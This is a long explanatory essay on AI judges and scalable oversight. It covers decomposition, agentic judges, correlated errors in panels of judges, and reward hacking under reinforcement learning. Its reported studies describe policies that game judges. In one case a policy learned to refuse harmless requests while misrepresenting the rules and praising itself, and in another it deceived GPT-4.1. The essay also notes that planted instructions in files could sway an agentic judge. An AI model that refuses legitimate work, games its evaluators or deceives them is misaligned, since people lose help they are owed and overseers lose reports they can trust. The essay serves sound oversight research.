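Guessing a digit at random would be right 10% of the time. Yang and colleagues prove that a slightly larger transformer can read the full text and use only the current subproblem, so the chain's failure wasn't due to a lack of capacity. But training tends to find the simplest rule that fits the examples, and the full text allows simpler rules than the correct one. If a value from an inner calculation equals the final answer throughout training, for instance, the chain learns to copy it. The recursive model can't learn that shortcut because the value is never in its input.

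A judge trained on its verdicts could pick up similar habits. If, during training, solutions that pass the first five checks nearly always pass the sixth, a judge that can see those results may stop doing the sixth properly. This is a guess, since these experiments used tiny networks on symbolic tasks. The training data also marked exactly where each subproblem began and ended, much as the hand-coded expert did in the 2018 experiment. Nobody can mark up an essay that precisely.

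With large models, the results are more mixed. *Recursive Language Models*, an earlier paper, stored a long document outside the model's context and let the model write code to search it and call itself on excerpts. This is close to how H would handle a hundred-page design document. In a reproduction, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), one level of subcalls greatly improved results on complex questions about long inputs but made them worse on simple look-ups. The reproduction also found that models made redundant subcalls and used huge numbers of tokens.

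### Errors that spread and context that goes missing

Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge has to check a report that makes 20 claims, one of them false. In a tree of subquestions, a separate copy of the model checks each claim, catching a false one 95% of the time and wrongly flagging a true one 2% of the time. The chance that all 19 true claims pass is 0.98¹⁹, or about 68%, so the tree flags at least one true claim about 32% of the time. If the judge rejected every report with a flag, it would reject about a third of the reports in which all 20 claims are true.

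Checking flagged claims a second time helps a lot if the errors are independent. If a claim counts as false only when both checks flag it, the judge catches the false claim 90% of the time and wrongly flags a true one in less than 1% of reports. This takes little extra compute, because on average only one or two claims need a second check. If the false alarms have a common cause, though, the second check will repeat them.

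Missing context is one such cause. If claim 14 is "the second trial used the same dose", a copy that sees only that sentence can't check it, however many times it tries. Splitting can also hide faults in how claims fit together. One section of a report may assume a factory closes in March while another counts its output for the whole year. A copy that sees only one of these sections would not notice the conflict.

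A judge that uses one long chain of thought reads both sections and may notice the conflict, but its early mistakes stay in its context. If it misreads a table's euros as dollars while checking claim 3, it will probably misjudge every later claim that uses the table. In a tree, each copy of the judge reads the table separately, and most of them may read it correctly.

Developers can give each copy the whole report along with its own claim. Yang, Srebro and Li similarly showed the original puzzle to every subcall when they trained a recursive model on logic puzzles. Sharing the whole report restores the missing context, but with 20 claims the model reads the report 20 times. Christiano also hoped that dividing the input would protect against misleading passages, and this approach gives up some of that protection.

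### Splitting a judgement into subquestions

All of this assumes that someone can find good subquestions. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) wrote that the capability of amplified systems depends on whether people can always break a task they can't do into easier ones. If some tasks need a flash of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, amplification will fail on them. In the late 2010s, the research organisation Ought studied the same question in its work on "factored cognition", in which each person worked on a small part of a problem and saw only a little of the whole. Ought studied how people decompose problems, so its work is more relevant to H's part in the scheme than to what a language model does when it judges.

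In *SESSE*, Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026) at Apple took AI judges that reason step by step to pick the better of two answers, and replaced that single judgement with many narrow ones. The judge first compared 1,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench in the ordinary way. For the pairs it got wrong, it wrote subquestions that might have led to the right verdict, each with a condition attached, such as "if the user asks for code, which answer handles errors better?". The researchers sorted these into 25 groups and kept up to 10 questions in each. For each new pair, the judge decides which groups are relevant, answers each question in them with A, B or "not applicable", and chooses the answer with the most votes.

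They compared the two methods on 1,000 other pairs, leaving out those where the vote was tied.

| Judge | One judgement | Split into subquestions | Tied votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |

Splitting did not improve any of the three judges. The difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash was not statistically significant, but the two weaker judges did significantly worse. Leaving out ties slightly favors the split method. Settling them by coin flip would widen the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1.2 points to about 1.8. With ten questions per group, the method made about 282 model calls per pair, compared with one for the ordinary judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with two questions per group, which cuts the number of calls by about four fifths but still leaves dozens per pair.

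Splitting had large effects in both directions, which the averages don't show. On one set of requests that a model should refuse, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 75.9% to 91.5%, because explicit questions about refusal caught something the single judgement had missed. On another set, where requests sound dangerous but are harmless, accuracy fell by about 27% in relative terms because the judge applied safety questions to cases that didn't need them. Lee and colleagues attribute most of Flash Lite's loss to the same fault. SESSE's judge chooses the groups before seeing any subanswers, so unlike H it can't drop a line of questioning after an unhelpful reply.

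Better subquestions didn't help the weakest judge, Qwen2-VL-7B. When Lee and colleagues gave it questions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, its best accuracy stayed at 66.3%. It apparently struggled to answer the questions, regardless of which model wrote them.

The method also lost accuracy on code and reasoning. Lee and colleagues say this is because narrow questions can't establish whether a program runs or a derivation holds from beginning to end. Counting votes probably makes this worse. If answer A has clearer names, better comments and a neater layout, but only answer B runs, A wins three votes to one. A person combining the subanswers would see that running matters more than the other three and choose B.

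SESSE is evidence against the idea that splitting a judgement is worth the extra work on ordinary pairs of answers, where one judge can already consider everything relevant at once. It doesn't show that trees in general fail, because it has only one level of questions, written in advance. Every copy also reads both complete answers, so SESSE provides little evidence on whether splitting protects a judge from misleading text. The models are older too, and a stronger judge might answer its subquestions more reliably. Lee and colleagues mainly recommend SESSE because a person can check each vote separately, which makes it easier to find out why a judge went wrong.

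### Splitting the question or fetching new evidence

In amplification, a subquestion can break a judgement into easier parts or obtain a fact that H didn't have, such as the solubility of salt. SESSE's subquestions only break up the judgement, since every copy is the same model reading the same two answers. If an agent reports that it has saved a file and passed all the tests, the judge has to open the folder and run the tests to check, because dividing the report into parts can't establish whether it is true.

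Judges that do this are often called agentic. They may search the web, run code, query a database or inspect what an agent left behind. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares five such judges with three reasoning judges that use no tools, using published scores where they existed and its own runs where they didn't. The agentic judges had no uniform advantage. The table gives the overall accuracy of five of the eight judges on three benchmarks of answer pairs.

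| Judge | How it checks | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIR-Judge | Reasons and runs code | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| VerifiAgent | Checks completeness and consistency, then picks a tool | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Gives each aspect to a separate verifier and adds up the approvals | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| Think-RM | Reasons without tools | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
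| RM-R1 | Reasons without tools | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

Training is a likely reason for this result. TIR-Judge is a dedicated judge model, while VerifiAgent and Multi-Agent Verification ran on the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. TIR-Judge also runs code, whereas Multi-Agent Verification mostly divides up the work. That difference isn't enough to conclude that evidence helps more than splitting, because VerifiAgent uses tools as well and does badly.

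A good part of TIR-Judge's lead on RM-Bench probably comes from its training or its base model rather than from the evidence it gathers. It beat the best of the three judges without tools by 12.3 points on code and 8.0 on mathematics, where running a program should help. But it also led by 10.8 points on chat, where a program can check little beyond a word count.

These benchmarks are also a poor test of whether fetching evidence helps, because each pair of answers usually contains most of what a judge needs. You et al. point out that such tests don't separate the effects of planning, tool use and gathering evidence. A cleaner experiment would have one model judge the same code changes under four conditions: as a whole or through subquestions, each with or without the results of running the code. This would measure the value of decomposition separately from the value of evidence. Evidence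 will probably matter more for judging agents that act on files and websites, since an agent's own account of what it did may be wrong or incomplete.

Fetching evidence only partly solves the problem of informed oversight. A test run can reveal that a program fails on an empty file even if neither the judge nor the policy predicted the failure. But if the policy copied a design from a source it saw in training, the judge can detect this only by searching for that source and finding it.

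Agentic judges also bring back some of the chain's problems. Many work in stages, where one component writes a list of criteria, another collects evidence and a third gives the verdict. You et al. warn that a flawed list or badly chosen evidence at the start limits every later stage, so splitting the work among several agents doesn't ensure that each judges afresh. A judge that opens files and web pages may also find instructions in them written to influence its verdict. A policy in training often writes those files, which would give it another way to influence the judge.

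## Whether panels of judges add independent judgement

Developers can use a panel of judges instead of dividing one judgement into parts. Each judge assesses the whole answer, and a rule combines their verdicts. Panels can be arranged in three ways, which remove different kinds of error.

In the simplest panel, one judge assesses the same answer several times. A vote among its runs will usually correct an occasional slip, such as a misread minus sign, but not an error repeated in every run, such as relying on a false theorem. A vote among different models can also correct a repeated error, provided most of the other models don't make the same error.

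In the third arrangement, the judges discuss the answer before they vote. A judge that notices a division by zero can point it out to two others that missed it. Without discussion, they would outvote it. But discussion also makes each judge's verdict depend on what the others wrote, so a persuasive mistake can spread too.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three judges each misjudge 20% of answers, and their errors are independent. Exactly two of them err on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6% of answers and all three on 0.2³ = 0.8%, so the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. With nine such judges, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time.

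The errors of real judges overlap. The correlation r between two judges' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same answers. With an average correlation of r, n votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. Nine judges at r = 0.5 are worth 9 / 5 = 1.8 votes, and no number of judges at that correlation would be worth more than 2.

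This formula gives the number of independent judges whose average verdict would vary as much as the panel's, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose three judges are each wrong 20% of the time with r = 0.5, so the formula gives 1.5 votes. If all three err together on 12% of answers and each errs alone on a different 8%, the majority is wrong 12% of the time. But if all three err together on only 4%, and each pair errs together without the third on a different 8%, the majority is wrong 28% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

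### A jury of small models

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues popularised the mixed panel in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). They replaced GPT-4, then the usual judge, with three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The judges read a question, a model's answer and a reference answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The table shows agreement with human annotators on three sets of factual questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

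| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost between an eighth and a seventh as much. But it barely beat its best member, and Haiku alone did slightly better on HotpotQA. GPT-4's low score on Natural Questions also had a cause unrelated to panels. It had apparently been bringing in outside knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference, and telling it not to "overthink" raised its agreement from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel had a clearer advantage in ranking chatbots, where its scores had a correlation of 0.917 with a public leaderboard, compared with 0.883 for its best members.

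Developers often don't know in advance which judge will be best, so a panel is more useful in practice than these comparisons suggest. The best individual judge changed from one set of questions to another, but the panel came first or second every time.

### Different models, same mistakes

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their errors may overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this overlap on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

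Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. Pairs of accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company, architecture and size. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that discounts the agreement two accurate models would reach by chance. They compared only models from different developers, so the trend doesn't simply reflect companies reusing their own work. They warned that it could undermine juries of models.

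Shared errors can make a vote worse than its best voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote got 84.3% of the questions right and the best model got 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The models in all three studies answered the questions themselves. Judges have the easier task of assessing an existing answer, so their errors could in principle overlap less.

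### Nine judges, about two votes

Panels of judges don't seem to add independent judgement. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) assembled nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and tested them on four tasks. Three of the tasks came from a collection in which 100 people had labelled each item. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more likely explanation of a short story. The fourth task used pairs of answers from RewardBench, and the judge chose the better one. Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel's vote would have been if the same judges had erred independently.

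| Task | Worth in independent votes | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items. When all nine agreed on a verdict, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. With independent judges, only about one unanimous verdict in 5,000 would have been wrong. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped.

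Two features of the study make these figures look somewhat worse than they would in ordinary grading. First, identifying the best single judge requires the correct answers, so a developer without them might pick one that does worse than the panel. Second, on the sentence tasks, "wrong" means disagreeing with most of the 100 people, on items that Kohli chose partly because people disagreed about them. A judge could be marked wrong for the reasonable answer that a man playing a guitar on a stage isn't necessarily performing for an audience. But the overlap remained on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, with the nine judges worth 2.7 votes, and this second problem doesn't arise on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

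Reasoning step by step made Kohli's judges less independent on MNLI, one of the sentence tasks. The judges normally gave a one-word verdict on these tasks. When they reasoned first, the average correlation between their errors on MNLI rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Perhaps reasoning pushed them all towards a stricter reading of "follows from" than most people use.

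Enlarging the panel doesn't help much either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three collections and found them worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes. They also found that the spread of the judges' verdicts matched the spread of human opinion about as closely as two to four randomly chosen people would. They extrapolate that adding more judges of the same kind would hardly improve the match.

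### Designing diversity in

A defender of panels can reply that nobody chose these judges for their differences. Developers could select judges with different training, or give them different roles or evidence.

Choosing different companies does little. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.9 votes, slightly less than before. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that strong judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak judges did more. Errors of strong judges and small open models correlated at only 0.07, as this comparison on RewardBench 2 and a set of safety-related answer pairs reflects:

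| Panel | RewardBench 2: votes | RewardBench 2: accuracy | Safety pairs: votes | Safety pairs: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Six strong models (those three and three Geminis) | 1.9 | 90.0% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

On RewardBench 2, the panel of the three strongest judges had the fewest independent votes but gave the most accurate verdicts. Adding weaker judges nearly tripled the number of independent votes and lowered accuracy, so that number doesn't measure a panel's quality. The mixed panel did best on the safety pairs, where the strong judges had little advantage. There, the three strong judges averaged 71% individually but scored 68% by majority vote, much like the invented panel whose errors came in pairs. With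 300 pairs in the test, differences of three points could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues chose judges more carefully, starting with the five or seven most accurate and replacing at most two to find panels that were both more accurate and more varied. Measured variety rose by 25% to 56%, and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. Selecting for variety therefore improves accuracy slightly, but the search needs items with known answers.

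Giving judges different instructions is easier than using different models, but apparently adds less independence. Hossain and colleagues had each of their five small models judge in two ways, by comparing the answers directly and by rating each one and then comparing the ratings. Judges that shared a method were no more correlated on RewardBench 2 than judges that didn't. Retraining one model from a different random starting point added only 0.11 of a vote. These are modest variations, and a judge told to act as a hostile security reviewer might differ more from the others. But Multi-Agent Verification, which gives each aspect of an answer to a separate verifier, had no general advantage in the comparison by You and colleagues.

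The best argument is for giving judges different evidence. Judges that only read a polished but faulty program may all find it convincing, while a judge that runs it will see it crash. Under a simple majority vote, however, two judges that only read the program could outvote the one that ran it. None of the panels above tested the value of different evidence, since all their members saw the same material.

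### Self-preference

Panels have a better record against biases that belong to one judge, the best known of which is a judge's preference for its own answers. Some of that preference is justified. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on questions with known solutions. On mathematics questions where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in about 97% of the cases where it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to prefer their own answer. Reasoning before the verdict made judges substantially less likely to prefer their own wrong answers, and long reasoning helped most, so reasoning can weaken a bias specific to one judge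 even if it strengthens the errors that judges share.

A panel dilutes self-preference because each member favours a different model. Verga and colleagues measured the gap between a judge's scores and human scores on multi-step questions. The standard deviation of that gap across the graded models was 6.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.2 for the panel. Some judges underrate their own answers. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ten models' ratings of their own answers with the other judges' ratings, and the differences ranged from −38% for GPT-4o to +90% for GLM-4-Flash. They trained a small network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the group's consensus. On 100 new prompts, the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. They acknowledged that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the consensus is only a "bias average".

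Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Using another company's model as the judge therefore prevents the policy's model from favouring its own answers, but a judge that makes the same mistake as the policy will still approve the resulting answer.

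### Judges that discuss

*Auto-PRE* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes a small comparison of discussion with voting. One method tested, ChatEval, has two copies of GPT-3.5 debate which of two answers is better. The table shows how often each method agreed with human preferences.

| Method | Summaries | Open questions | Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One GPT-3.5 | 64.7% | 60.8% | 68.1% |
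| Two GPT-3.5 judges debating | 65.8% | 73.7% | 68.2% |
| Pooled verdicts of different models | 74.0% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| Pooled verdicts of models that passed a test | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.6% |
| One GPT-4 | 73.7% | 78.2% | 80.9% |

Debate helped a great deal on open questions and hardly at all elsewhere. When the judges instead scored each answer from 1 to 5, debate lowered agreement on summaries from 68.4% to 56.9% and on dialogue from 68.1% to 60.8%. The pooled verdicts look better than the debated ones, but they came from models of different ability, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of discussion. The models are also old. A fairer test of discussion would use judges with different knowledge, because two copies of the same model have the same blind spots.

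The test for joining the pool needed no human labels. A model passed if its verdicts stayed the same when the order of the answers changed, if it preferred a relevant answer to a well-written irrelevant one, and if it was more confident on easier comparisons. Excluding poor judges raised the pool's performance from clearly below GPT-4's on two of the three tasks to roughly level with it.

### Outvoting a failure

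Christiano's scheme for reliability relied on copies rarely failing at the same time. If three copies each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, a majority vote divides the error rate by about 33. If the failures instead correlate at 0.4, close to what Kohli measured, any two given copies fail together with probability 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.4%. A majority fails at least that often, so the vote divides the error rate by at most 2.5. If each round of capability amplification multiplies errors by 10, holding the error rate steady would take at least two and a half rounds of voting per capability round, compared with less than one if failures were independent. Later votes would also reduce errors less, because the errors that survive the first vote are the ones the copies share. Kohli's judges erred far more often than 1% of the time, so the correlation might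 differ for rare failures.

Voting provides part of the promised reliability by removing random slips and diluting one model's peculiarities. The remaining errors recur whenever certain inputs appear. They belong to the problem Christiano called security, and a vote among copies can't fix them. Kohli's judges often made the same mistakes on the same items even though they came from seven model families, which weakens the reasonable hope that panels of different models would fix these errors. Reinforcement learning against a panel would reward the policy for finding more of the shared errors.

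## What happens when a model is trained against a reasoning judge

The experiments on thinking, splitting and voting used answers that already existed. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers and learns from the judge's scores, so a judging error that is rare on a fixed test can become common during training. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of a benchmark's answers, but accepts one style of wrong answer nine times in ten. If one in a thousand benchmark answers has that style, the error lowers the judge's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But a policy that happens to write such an answer will usually get a high reward and write more like it. It may end up writing little else, and the judge would then be wrong about most of the answers it reads.

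### The peak and the decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in plain reward models. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a "gold-standard" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked the gold-standard score. That score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

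For best-of-n, where the reward model picks the highest-scoring of n answers, the gold-standard score followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold-standard score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 answers raises d to 3, and the score drops to 0.75. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with βd replaced by β log d.

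Larger reward models reached higher peaks. A common safeguard, the KL penalty, lowers the policy's reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no comparable law for the amount of preference data, so developers can't calculate how many more labels they would need to train safely for longer.

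Random error alone would not produce the decline. If a score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scored one point higher would be half a point better on average. The policy would keep improving, though more slowly than its scores suggested. A decline therefore suggests that the judge's errors depend on features of the answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as training that raises the bias in a judge's score instead of the true quality.

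Benchmark accuracy poorly predicts how much of this bias a policy will exploit. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models did not produce better policies, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes from its own tests that high accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. *R-Align* (2026) found the same with judges that write out their verdicts. It compared Qwen3-14B with a generative reward model, RRM-32B. The two had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and each gave steadily rising rewards to the policy trained with it. On separate tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

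### Which flaw a policy finds first

A policy can only learn to exploit a flaw that it happens to find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. Before training, they measured how often the policy wrote each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted each kind. The product of the two rates, which they call exposure, is the expected number of undeserved rewards.

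Their policies wrote 256 answers per training step. Suppose 1% of these have a flaw that the judge misses 90% of the time, and 4% have a different flaw that it misses half the time. The first flaw is rewarded about 2.3 times per step and the second about 5.1 times, so the policy should learn the second flaw sooner, even though the judge is better at catching it.

Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw they exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six of those runs it was also the flaw the judge missed most often. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than guessing. One verifier judged 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, and the model it was built from judged 93.3% correctly. On hard problems, policies exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original model in one.

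Some of these judges accepted answers with no content, even though they had a reference answer to compare against. The rate ranged from almost never to most of the time, depending on the judge. But Lyu and colleagues had first trained their policies to write such answers occasionally, because the original policy almost never did. Without that training, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which flaw a policy finds first than about how soon an ordinary policy finds one.

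Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training method scores answers in groups of eight and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If the judge wrongly accepts a worthless answer to a hard problem, that answer may be the only one in its group to get a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. The effect is much weaker on easy problems, because most of the group is correct. This is bad for oversight, since developers most need the judge on hard problems.

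### Plain and reasoning judges in the same experiment

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) is the most direct test of reasoning judges in training. The team, from Meta and Yale University, is a different group from the one behind DeepSeek's judge. They reused the gold-standard design on open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model whose weights and written reasoning are public. It scored about 164,000 training examples on a scale from 0 to 9.

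The judges were Qwen3 models. The plain ones, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score immediately. The reasoning ones, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning along with its score. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81,

where s is the gold standard's score and ŝ is the judge's. A judge that gives 7 when the gold standard gave 9 earns about 0.95. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish in the right format.

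The team then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on about 117,000 other requests for up to 1,200 steps. During training, both the training judge and the gold standard scored the policies' answers to 1,000 requests kept out of training. In the default setup, running a reasoning judge took as many processors as training the policy.

The policies exploited every plain judge. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they were trained against, while their gold-standard scores fell. With larger judges, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later, much as in the 2022 study, but the policies exploited the 14-billion-parameter judge too. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with that judge and the Llama policy, and none prevented the exploitation.

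With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the two scores rose together. The gold-standard score climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. For policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, the gold-standard score eventually declined, although less than with a plain judge of the same size.

Taken at face value, the curves for the two larger judges match the equivalence view's prediction. Policies trained against a fixed judge, with no critic, kept improving for over a thousand steps according to a stronger judge held out of training. But the sudden acceleration was odd, so the team read some of the answers.

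The team inspected more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. The policy had learned to use one strategy consistently. It refused ordinary, harmless requests and surrounded the refusal with text that misrepresented what the rules allowed and praised its own response. The gold standard gave these answers high scores. Its instructions already said to mark down answers written to win high scores, because the team had seen such behaviour in early trials. Revising the instructions several more times to target this strategy didn't help.

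The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's, the Llama policy scored 89.6%. Of the other models listed, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher, at 92.4%. On the benchmark's hard technical requests, the policy scored only 39.1%. But a second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical requests, close to o3's 86.8%. This second policy used similar deceptions, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat requirements the policy had made up as if the user had set them.

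The policies built on Qwen models scored much lower on Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the starting model made the difference. Their published examples also come from Llama policies. It is therefore less clear how much of the Qwen policies' rise in gold-standard scores was genuine.

### What the small judges inherited

The team varied the judges' training to find out why the reasoning judges behaved differently. It trained some of them without the gold standard's reasoning, using only reinforcement learning on its scores. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold standard on ordinary answers, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

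| Judge | Agreement | Policies scored highly with the gold standard at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | No |
| Plain, 14 billion, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, learned from scores only | 85.1 | No |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, learned from scores only | 86.0 | No |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, also imitated the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
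| Reasoning, 8 billion, also imitated the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

Training judges on the gold standard's own reasoning made the difference between success and failure. Agreement didn't predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement failed, and the two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges produced opposite results even though their agreement differed by less than a point. Writing out reasoning wasn't enough either, since policies exploited the reasoning judges trained only on scores in much the same way as the judges that didn't reason.

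Most likely, imitation passed on the large judge's preferences in detail, including its flaws, so a policy that learned to deceive the small judge also learned to deceive the large one. The judges that learned only from scores had different flaws. Exploiting those flaws didn't raise the gold-standard score, and the gap between the two scores revealed the exploitation. Liu and colleagues draw a milder conclusion, that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning can be critical to its success.

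Inheritance can't be the whole explanation, because the same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, and none of the judges had learned from GPT-4.1. Perhaps the better-trained judges blocked the easy exploits, leaving deception strong enough to work on language models in general. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, a stronger judge held out of training is an unreliable check on exploitation, because the policy may deceive it without having trained against it.

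The amount of reasoning also mattered. The team trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning of different lengths. Agreement rose from 79.88 with an average of 43 tokens to 85.99 with 200 and 89.34 with 982. Policies trained with the briefest judge reached high rewards fastest and exploited it most severely. The middle judge produced stronger policies, but their average gold-standard scores stayed below those of policies trained with the longest-reasoning judge. This is good evidence that longer reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit, but weak evidence that it makes the policy better, because the policies trained with the longest-reasoning judge include the ones that learned to deceive.

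### Judging by a rubric

Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for each request. For a medical question, one criterion might be whether the answer names the warning signs that call for a doctor. A rubric resembles a set of subquestions, and a good one might make it harder for a policy to score well by making a good general impression.

In the Meta and Yale experiment, the gold-standard judge wrote the rubrics from the request alone. The rubrics raised the untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold standard from 41.7 to 60.9 and the trained judge's from 87.8 to 89.7. Policies still exploited the non-reasoning judge that used the rubrics, but the result doesn't show how a reasoning judge with a rubric would fare.

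By May 2026, other developers had reported early signs of the same problem, including policies that wrote long evaluations of themselves, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) noted that nobody had studied it systematically. Two later papers propose remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific rubrics and found that they learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better responses. It proposes removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward only some of the time. This raised a stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another, and narrowed the gap between that judge's scores and the training judge's. The improvement is modest, and the Meta and Yale results are a reason for some caution about it, because another language model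 measured it.

*RubricArmor* (2026) simulates a policy gaming the rubric and repairs the faults this exposes before training begins. It argues that fixed rubrics have no built-in protection against exploitation, while rubrics that developers revise during training respond only to what the policy has already done. How well the simulation works depends on whether the simulated policy finds the tricks that a real one would find after a thousand training steps.

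### Errors that became more convincing

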